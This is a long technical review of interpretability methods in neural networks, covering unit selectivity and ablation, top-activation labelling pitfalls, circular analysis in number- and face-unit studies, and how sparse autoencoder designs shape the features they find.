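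Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image networks, one at a time. If the networks relied most on selective units, removing those units should have done the most damage. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Pooling the layers may explain part of this negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth while ablation does more damage in early layers. When the researchers analyzed each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later layers showed none.

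They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects wheels could be important for recognizing cars, bicycles and ambulances and still have a modest class selectivity index.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of places and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

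For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this is chance, because the worst result among 365 classes, with 200 test images each, will look bad even if removing the unit has no systematic effect. But chance should produce gains as large as the losses, and the largest gains were slight. Zhou and colleagues also found that the index predicts this class-level damage fairly well, even though it fails to predict the damage to overall accuracy. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that the damaged class isn't always the one the unit responds to most.

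A test of specialisation therefore has to measure damage where the claim predicts it. Leavitt and Morcos later proposed such a test. If a network relies on curve-selective neurons, ablating them should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If single neurons are what matters, ablating a direction spread across many neurons should do less damage.

### Training a network to be less selective

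Ablation can mislead when several units do the same job, because removing any one of them changes little. It also can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. The experiments in *Selectivity considered harmful* therefore changed the training. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The researchers added a term to it:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity index)

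A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell back to its original level only when the index reached 0.12. In a CIFAR-10 network, the researchers cut the index by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

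A network could meet the penalty by moving its class signals from single units to combinations of units. The researchers checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest index. That highest index also fell, except in the last two layers, where it barely changed.

A network could also meet the penalty by raising its biases, which would leave its units as informative about class as before. This would have the same effect as lowering the threshold, and in the threshold table, moving the threshold from 0 to −3 lowers the index from 0.46 to 0.14 while leaving the separation between the classes intact. The researchers saw a similar fall on a second selectivity measure, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, unless that measure has the same weakness. The experiments show that networks don't need a high index, but not that they can do without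 units that distinguish classes.

### Selective and active

The index does not account for the size of a response. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that size matters a great deal. They sorted the units in each layer of four image networks into a four-by-four grid by selectivity, measured as a plain difference between averages, and by overall activity, with the same number of units in each cell. They then removed the units in one cell at a time and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of possible answers.

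Removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage in all four networks. In one AlexNet layer, it pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. Few other cells mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but other cells also had sizeable effects in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

Hayne and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a weighted sum of activations, on the units in each cell. The probes identified a class well from units that responded less to it than to other classes, yet removing those units did not affect how well the network recognised the class. An accurate probe shows that the units carry information about the class, but the network may not use it.

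They describe the link between a unit's position in the grid and its importance as discontinuous, with a jump at the corner cell. The grid is too coarse to really establish that, because the corner cell includes every extreme unit, however far out it lies. A steep but smooth rise in importance would also look like a jump.

### Selectivity early in training

If networks can do without selective units, why do they learn them? Ranadive and colleagues tracked the index while training networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity reduced the final accuracy if it was applied from the start, but made little difference if it began after the first epoch.

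The researchers conclude that the selective units in these layers of a finished network remain from an earlier stage of training, when they were useful. The ablation results only partly support this. Removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, but removing random units did even more damage at every stage, except in the last group of layers, where selective units mattered more throughout. The penalty was also very strong and may have disrupted early learning in some other way. A penalty one twentieth as large had little effect, even from the start of training.

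### Localizers in language models

Studies of language models often select units with a localizer, a technique from brain imaging. To locate a person's language network, neuroscientists find the brain areas that respond more when the person reads sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in language models. When they set the activations of the units with the largest differences to zero, the models got much worse at language tasks.

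Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that this result could have nothing to do with language. Language models contain a few outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer. These activations are likely to differ greatly between almost any two sets of texts, so a localizer for any subject could select these neurons. They are also so important to the model overall that just rounding their values can ruin it. Removing them would therefore damage the model's performance on that subject along with everything else.

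Setting activations to zero adds to the problem because a language model's activations are seldom zero, so ablation can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. This matters less in ReLU networks, where activations are often zero. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to zero in their image networks did less damage than setting it to its average.

In two 2025 studies, disabling grammar-related units affected models much more than disabling random ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern lowered performance by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, disabling 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the model's next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when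 equal numbers of random neurons were disabled in each layer.

These units clearly matter for grammar. But a random sample contains few outliers, so the comparison doesn't resolve Hanna and colleagues' objection. Measuring only the damage to grammar also can't show that a unit does little else. The syntax study found no significant link between how consistently a grammatical pattern picked out the same units and how much damage removing them did, so a unit can respond reliably without being important.

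*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) ran a tougher test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. One localizer targeted theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing ten stories about people's false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Another compared hard and easy arithmetic. The researchers zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%.

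Removing the highest-scoring units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the benchmarks. Removing the lowest-scoring units did the most damage on a set of mathematics problems. Removing the arithmetic units affected theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

Twenty stories are very little data for ranking so many units, so the top 1% probably includes many that got there by luck, like the noise units above. Jamaa and colleagues themselves recommend broader sets of stimuli. The result for the lowest units is harder to explain. Some of them may have had large negative activations, in which case zeroing them would have been a major change.

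The evidence on theory-of-mind localizers is mixed. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used them on 20 models, with the least active units as a control. It found that the selected units generally contributed to pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker implies).

### Choosing units by their effect

The best evidence for specialisation in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which didn't select units by their activity. The study covered six models and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

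For every neuron, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation on one problem were replaced by its activation on the other. The estimate is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the gradient, which is how much the preference changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first problem and 1.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4, the swap should lower the preference by about 0.2.

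They then actually made the swap for the top 0.1% of neurons from each task and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

| Domain of the swapped neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

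Across all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% between domains. Outlier neurons can't easily explain this, since disturbing them should harm every domain. The result isn't circular, because the comparison leaves out the task used to select the neurons. The pattern held at cutoffs from the top 0.05% to the top 5%. In GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. So the choice of tasks and the method alone do not produce the full pattern.

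Hanna and colleagues had found much weaker divisions in five smaller models. They looked for circuits, sets of connections that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model when everything else is disrupted. Circuits for two different grammar tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a grammar circuit and a circuit for something like tracking objects or recalling capitals. Still, circuits for one grammar task worked better on other grammar tasks than on non-grammar tasks. The two studies differ in model size, tasks, and whether they count neurons or connections, so it is hard to say which difference contributes most to their different results.

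Han and colleagues describe the neurons for different domains as largely distinct. The top neurons overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If overlap means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%. By that measure, tasks in different domains share far more of their top neurons than chance would produce, though even two tasks in the same domain share fewer than a quarter of theirs.

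This is good evidence that groups of neurons are specialised, but much weaker evidence that individual neurons fall into four separate kinds. The study counts a neuron as shared if it ranks in the top 0.1% for two or more domains, so a neuron just inside the cutoff for arithmetic and just outside it for physics counts as an arithmetic neuron. The average drops in accuracy could be the same if neurons ranged smoothly from serving one domain to serving all four.

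## What happens when only the strongest activations are examined?

To label a unit, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and look for something the top ten or twenty have in common. They do this because nobody can read a million sentences for each of thousands of units, weak activations are often hard to interpret, and strong ones tend to have more effect on the network's output. But keeping only the top twenty also imposes a threshold, because it discards every input that activates the unit less than the twentieth does. The analyst doesn't choose this threshold directly, since it depends on how many inputs are in the collection.

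### Purer at the top

Suppose a unit's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for the 1% of inputs that are about chess and on 0 for the rest. The table describes the inputs whose responses exceed different cutoffs, out of a million inputs. Precision is the share of inputs above the cutoff that are about chess, and recall is the share of chess inputs that are above the cutoff.

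| Cutoff | Inputs above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,500 | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 2,900 | 54% | 16% |
| 4 | 260 | 88% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14 | 98% | 0.13% |

Someone who reads only the top 14 inputs will probably see nothing but chess and call this a chess unit. They won't see the 5,000 chess inputs that produce responses below 2, or the 22,500 non-chess inputs that produce responses above 2. The unit looks purer when they examine less of its behaviour. This happened with the "Monarch butterfly" unit that Gale and colleagues examined in AlexNet.

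This purity does not require a boundary. Each increase of 1 in the unit's response multiplies the odds that the input is about chess by about 7.4, at every point on the scale. The odds are even at a response of about 3.3, but the unit's behavior does not change there.

A larger collection also makes the unit look more specific to chess. The top 20 of 10,000 inputs would include about 12 on chess, while the top 20 of a million would include 19 or 20.

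Examining only the strongest activations can also hide a second concept. Suppose that another 5% of inputs are about cooking, and that cooking raises the unit's response by 1. Of the inputs that produce a response above 2, 23% are about cooking and 15% are about chess. Above 5, chess makes up 88% and cooking only 10%, so someone who looked only at those inputs would mistake a polysemantic unit for a chess unit.

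### A latent for Arabic script

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a sparse autoencoder latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text of the small language model they examined. They measured the share of tokens in Arabic script at different activation levels. It was 25% among tokens that barely activate the latent and 98% among those with an activation above 5.

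This latent matches its label much better than the invented chess unit does. Even where the latent is most weakly active, Arabic script is nearly 200 times as common as in the text overall, and the latent's activation correlates at 0.74 with a separate measure of whether the text is Arabic. It misses some cases, such as several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different latent is active instead.

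Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their top examples. Their annotator, who didn't know which units were neurons and which were latents, therefore scored examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation. Scores above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the advantage of latents in this model doesn't come from looking only at the strongest activations. However, stronger activations fit the proposed labels better than weaker ones, possibly because some latents point in a slightly wrong direction.

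Bricken and colleagues also defend giving strong activations more weight. Their model has only one layer, so a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and mistakes about weak activations matter less. Many weak activations could still matter in total, but most of the Arabic latent's summed activation comes from Arabic text. The researchers accept that the argument is less secure for models with many layers.

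### One neuron, three meanings

Top examples also depend on where the inputs come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections. They read the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in the model's last layer.

The sentences from the question site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out or handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection would have supported a confident label for the neuron if the researchers had used it alone.

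Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top ten activations or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic. The four collections occupy different regions, each with its own clusters at the edge. A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly among the top activations. In the Quora collection, the most outlying 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, though the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

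Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, at 82%. This seems to conflict with the rotation experiment in Network Dissection, where mixing the units removed most of the distinct concepts. However, the two studies used different networks and different standards for a label. Network Dissection compared activations with a fixed list of concepts, while the BERT annotators could name any pattern they noticed. The annotators' averages ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set.

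BERT's neurons have some stable meaning, but the evidence comes from the full range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five equal groups, from least to most activating, and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four collections. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for about one in 13 million pairs.

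### Labels for weaker activations

Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so its label may not fit the other 99.5%. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. They mainly studied ResNet18, an image classifier. One unit responded to streets in every range, but the settings became more specific as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

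The researchers then checked 128 units by hand and found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked at the highest activations had found this for only 31% of units. But the new check covered five activation ranges per unit, which gave it more chances to find unrelated concepts. If each range independently had a 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would have at least one mixed range. The higher figure therefore shows that a clean label for the strongest activations is a poor guide to the rest, but not that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. The remaining 15% of units responded to related concepts in every range, which is better evidence of specialisation than any label based only on the strongest activations.

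Some weak activations are probably worth ignoring. The lowest range had a generic label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", in 93% of units, and an untrained network produced such labels in every range. But the share of generic labels was only 37% in the second-lowest range and 1% in the middle one, so keeping only the top 0.5% of activations discards much more than noise. The five ranges are also a product of the method, because the clustering algorithm always returns as many groups as the analyst requests. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the clustering.

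In language models, the strongest activations can even suggest the wrong subject. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) recorded neuron activations in a version of Llama on news stories about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Within a neuron, each subject's activations formed roughly a bell curve, and the curves had different centres. Neuron 1525 mainly responded to science and technology. Stories near the middle of that subject's curve were about microprocessors and similar topics, while those at the upper end mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet.

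Haider and colleagues also changed a neuron's output only when its activation was in the range for a particular subject. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other subjects than switching the neuron off completely. Changing fewer activations would tend to do less damage in any case, but the narrower intervention still suppressed the target subject effectively. The ranges don't fully separate the subjects, though, because the subjects' curves overlap. The overlap was smallest in the neurons that responded most strongly and much larger in the others.

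### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Examining only the strongest responses can also mislead when researchers select units instead of inputs. Suppose an analyst shows 20 faces and 20 other images to 10,000 units whose responses are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, then keeps the 100 units that respond most strongly to faces relative to the other images. On the original images, the chosen units' responses to faces are 0.84 standard deviations higher on average, but the average difference is zero on new images.

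Circular analysis means measuring an effect on the same data used to select it, as the class selectivity index does. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about it in 2009. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that such analyses gave brain-imaging researchers misleadingly large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Their title refers to a related error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "responses" in the salmon's brain because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

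### Units for numbers

Both errors are possible explanations for the number-selective units reported in image networks. Nasr and colleagues showed pictures of 1 to 30 dots to a network that had been trained to recognise objects but not to count. The pictures came in three styles that varied the size, spacing and shape of the dots, with seven images for each combination of number and style. They classed a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (P < 0.01) but not between styles, with no significant interaction between the two. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria.

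Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test with more images in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. With 20 images per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. In an untrained version of the network, 12.8% of the units passed the test with the original seven images. They conclude that the number sense was an illusion caused by testing so many units on so few images.

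The illusion seems real, but this explanation of it is incomplete. About 1% of units would pass the test for number by chance, however many units or images there were, so chance can't account for 9.6%. The fall to zero probably comes from the other half of the criterion, which requires a unit to show *no* significant effect of style. With more images, even a slight effect becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. Zhang and Wu's result is therefore good evidence that these units don't track number independently of the dots' appearance, but poor evidence that they don't respond to number at all. Units can still meet the criterion with more images. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to count dots, about 60% of its units passed with 100 images per combination.

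The original study also reported that the units' tuning curves looked like those of number neurons in monkeys. The researchers had grouped units by preferred number and averaged each group's responses. If the same responses determine both the group and the curve, the curve is bound to peak at the preferred number. A smooth decline on both sides is also expected, because a picture of 8 dots looks more like one of 10 than one of 28. Zhang and Wu obtained similar curves from untrained networks.

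Other researchers accept the units in untrained networks as real. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet and still found number tuning. They proposed such tuning as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises the proposed mechanism, in which some units become more active as the number of items rises, others become less active, and a weighted sum of the two kinds can peak at a number in between.

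That mechanism would make the tuning more than statistical noise, but "number unit" could still be a misleading name. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the preferred numbers in an untrained network cluster at the two ends of the tested range. A unit that simply responds more to fuller pictures would have a preferred number of 30 in this experiment, and of 50 if the pictures went up to 50.

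### Units for faces

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) looked for face-selective units in AlexNets with random weights. The networks were shown faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, and a unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces at P below 0.001, without correction for the number of units tested. An average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion. About 43 units would reach that significance level by chance, but half of them would respond less to faces, so chance would account for only about 22 of the 250.

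The researchers also avoided the simplest form of circularity by testing the selected units on four sets of new faces. The units still responded more to these than to other images. They responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so local details like an eye or a patch of skin don't fully explain the preference. But the untrained networks also had units selective for other kinds of object, which makes it less likely that random wiring favors faces in particular.

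Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, reached a different result. They required a unit to respond more to faces than to every other category, at a much stricter threshold, and then tested it on a separate set of images. All 36 trained networks had units that passed. None of the 20 untrained networks had units that met the criterion for faces, bodies or scenes. At a looser threshold, some units in untrained networks qualified, but their preferences didn't consistently hold for the new images.

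The strict threshold would exclude a weak but real preference, so failing to meet it is little evidence that no preference exists. The failure on new images is more serious and directly conflicts with Baek and colleagues' results. The two studies used different images and criteria, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also found that even in trained networks, face-selective units respond differently from the human brain's face area. That area's responses to 515 photographs were almost identical across people, with a typical correlation of 0.98 after correction for measurement noise. Even the best network's face-selective units fell 0.32 short of that correlation.

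### Testing labels on what they miss

The top examples alone can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds only to pets and six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three images that activate the neuron all show animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. Checking only the images that match a label can't show that the label is too narrow. Both dog images activate the neuron, so "dog" gets a perfect score, just as "pet" does. The overlap score from Network Dissection counts both kinds of error, and gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

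Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for the scores that researchers use to evaluate labels. They took the correct list of inputs that show a concept and either removed half of the entries at random or added enough wrong ones to double its length. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tested, five passed, including the overlap score and the ordinary correlation between activation and concept.

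Scoring only the top activations failed completely when wrong entries were added, because the strongest examples still matched. Bau and colleagues used a similar check alongside their overlap score, showing people 15 images with a unit's most activating regions highlighted and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units they considered interpretable, but they would also have had reason to accept overly broad labels.

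A common compromise, testing half on top examples and half on random ones, also did badly. Correlation detected the added entries for only about 60% of neurons. If a concept appears in 1% of inputs, doubling the list adds about one wrong entry per hundred inputs. A sample of 25 random inputs would then contain 0.25 wrong entries on average, so most samples would contain none.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. The overlap score passes, but if researchers apply it only to the top 0.5% of activations, they still count every weaker activation as if the unit had not activated at all.

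Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the text activates the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of public labels that failed. Texts about web development did not activate a latent labelled as responding to web development instructions. A latent labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper selected these cases to show the advantages of its own method, so they don't indicate how often public labels fail. The test also favours narrow labels, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out for generated inputs in general. For example, every film title containing "Hates" could activate the latent even if many other phrases did too.

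Labels based on extreme examples are particularly at risk of being too narrow. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts designed to activate a chosen latent. For 31% of the 512 latents tested, its best text produced a stronger activation than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. But labels that another model wrote from these texts matched only 38% of the held-out examples that activated the latent, compared with 71% for labels based on a comparison set of examples. The labels based on the generated texts were better at rejecting text that didn't activate the latent.

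## Do sparse autoencoders find features or impose them?

A label can be wrong because the researcher looked at too few of a unit's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise a problem before labeling begins, because training creates the latents that researchers then label. Whoever trains the SAE chooses how many latents it has and roughly how many can be active at once, and both choices affect what the latents respond to.

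### The encoder's cutoff

An SAE's two layers turn the model's activations at one token, x, into a reconstruction, x̂:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, which produces the latent activations z, and the second is the decoder. Each row of W holds one latent's encoder weights, each column of D is one latent's direction, and c is a constant. The function g sets most of the pre-activations, Wx + b, to zero. Training reduces

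loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latent activations)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises activity. Training keeps every column of D at length 1. Otherwise it could shrink the penalty without making the SAE sparser, for example by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

SAE designs differ mainly in g. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares three common choices. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps only pre-activations above a threshold θ, at their full value. TopK keeps the k largest on each input and needs no penalty, because k already limits how many latents are active. The example below applies each choice to the same five invented pre-activations.

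| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 1 | TopK, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A JumpReLU latent can't output anything between 0 and θ, so a histogram of its activations will show a gap between "off" and "on" even if its pre-activations vary smoothly, just as dropping the people of medium height created a gap between tall and short. Under TopK, whether latent C is active depends on the other latents. If one more of them had a pre-activation above 0.9, C would drop to zero even though its own pre-activation hadn't changed. The BatchTopK variant picks the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.

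### Cutting up a clock face

Suppose a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, like the tip of the hand on a 24-hour clock. A latent whose encoder weights have length 1 and point at 2 p.m. has the pre-activation cos δ + b, where δ is the angle between the hand and 2 p.m. and b is the bias. This varies smoothly over the day, with no natural cutoff. If b is 0, ReLU leaves the latent active for half the day. If b is −0.71, the latent is active for three hours on either side of 2 p.m., and if b is −0.97, for about one hour on either side. The firing threshold of cells in the visual cortex narrows their tuning in the same way, which is known as the iceberg effect.

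The sparsity penalty makes narrow latents worthwhile. Four latents, pointing at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., can reconstruct every time of day perfectly with at most two active at once. But a time halfway between two of these directions needs both, and their activations add up to 1.41 for a point of length 1 because the two directions partly cancel. Directions that are closer together cancel less. With n evenly spaced latents, the average total activation needed for perfect reconstruction is tan(π/n) / (π/n).

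| Latents | Stretch of the day that activates each | Average total activity | Error if only one latent can be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 hours | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 6 hours | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 2 hours | 1.01 | 0.6% |

The last column describes TopK with k = 1. The stretches then can't overlap, so each is half as long, and the SAE can only represent the circle by cutting it into separate pieces.

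Someone who examined the SAE with eight latents might report an "afternoon" feature, and someone who examined the one with 24 might report a "2 p.m." feature. Both labels would do well in tests on new text. But the dictionary size determines how many periods the SAE divides the day into, and the boundaries between them could fall anywhere.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent responded to its own arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. They call this division of the circle tiling, and worry that it could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. If 1% of inputs mention a time of day and one more tile lowers the loss on those inputs by 0.001, the average loss falls by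 0.00001. A first latent for another concept, lowering the loss by about 1 each time the concept appears, would reduce the average by no more than that if the concept appeared in one input in 100,000. In one of their simulations, a single continuous feature absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

But the SAEs did not tile the shape when Michaud and colleagues also let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, and extra latents soon stopped helping. The fixed bias is a likely reason. A latent with b = −0.97 responds to points within about an hour of 2 p.m. at distance 1, within four hours at distance 2, and to no points at distance 0.5. The researchers call the lack of tiling arguably their most important observation, and leave open which case real models resemble.

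### Years, colours and days in a language model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama 3.1 8B's activations on sets of sentences that differ mainly in one quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a colour. In layer 19, the activations for each quantity formed a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's output probabilities gradually. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network's output changes continuously along any path between two points.

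They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer. The latents' activations, plotted against the year, looked like the tuning curves of brain cells. Each latent covered a limited range of years that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. Some latents tracked the decade, while others responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years.

These SAEs tiled less neatly than the ones trained on a circle. An SAE could also represent a curve compactly, using a few latents that are all active for every value and whose directions span the space the curve occupies. In tests on artificial shapes, SAEs came closest to this compact solution when the number of active latents matched the number in the data. In Llama, reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents a compact solution would need. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "dilution" for the state between tiling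 and a compact solution, in which many partly redundant latents each cover a region.

Some of these divisions follow real boundaries. English has seven names for days, with none between Wednesday and Thursday, so a "Wednesday" latent corresponds to a word. A latent for years ending in 7 corresponds to a written digit. Temperature and colour are better candidates for artificial categories because they have few such boundaries.

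### What each design can see

Continuous variables are one case of a more general problem. Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE design assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts and will miss concepts arranged in other ways.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. It can pick out tall people but not people of medium height, because any cutoff that includes them also includes everyone taller. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions, some close to the centre and some farther out. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 only if the latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on clusters that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on the others.

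TopK has more flexible boundaries but uses the same number of active latents, k, for every concept. In a second test, the clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded the number of dimensions that cluster occupied. A small k therefore captures concepts with few dimensions better than concepts with many.

The researchers' own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between the input and a set of learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on some classes of photographs in an image model. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. In the two-dimensional test it also split one cluster in two, so a researcher who treated each latent as a category would have counted one too many.

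### Planting features and looking for them

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. But researchers can build artificial activations from features they have chosen, train an SAE on those activations, and check whether its directions match those features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

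In the easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) did almost as badly. Yet these three designs still explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations.

In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four SAE designs had the same reconstruction score, explaining 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor indicator of whether an SAE has found the right features.

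Recovery looks worse when measured by the number of features found than by their share of activity. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK therefore found nearly everything that occurs often, but that doesn't help much when searching for a rare behaviour.

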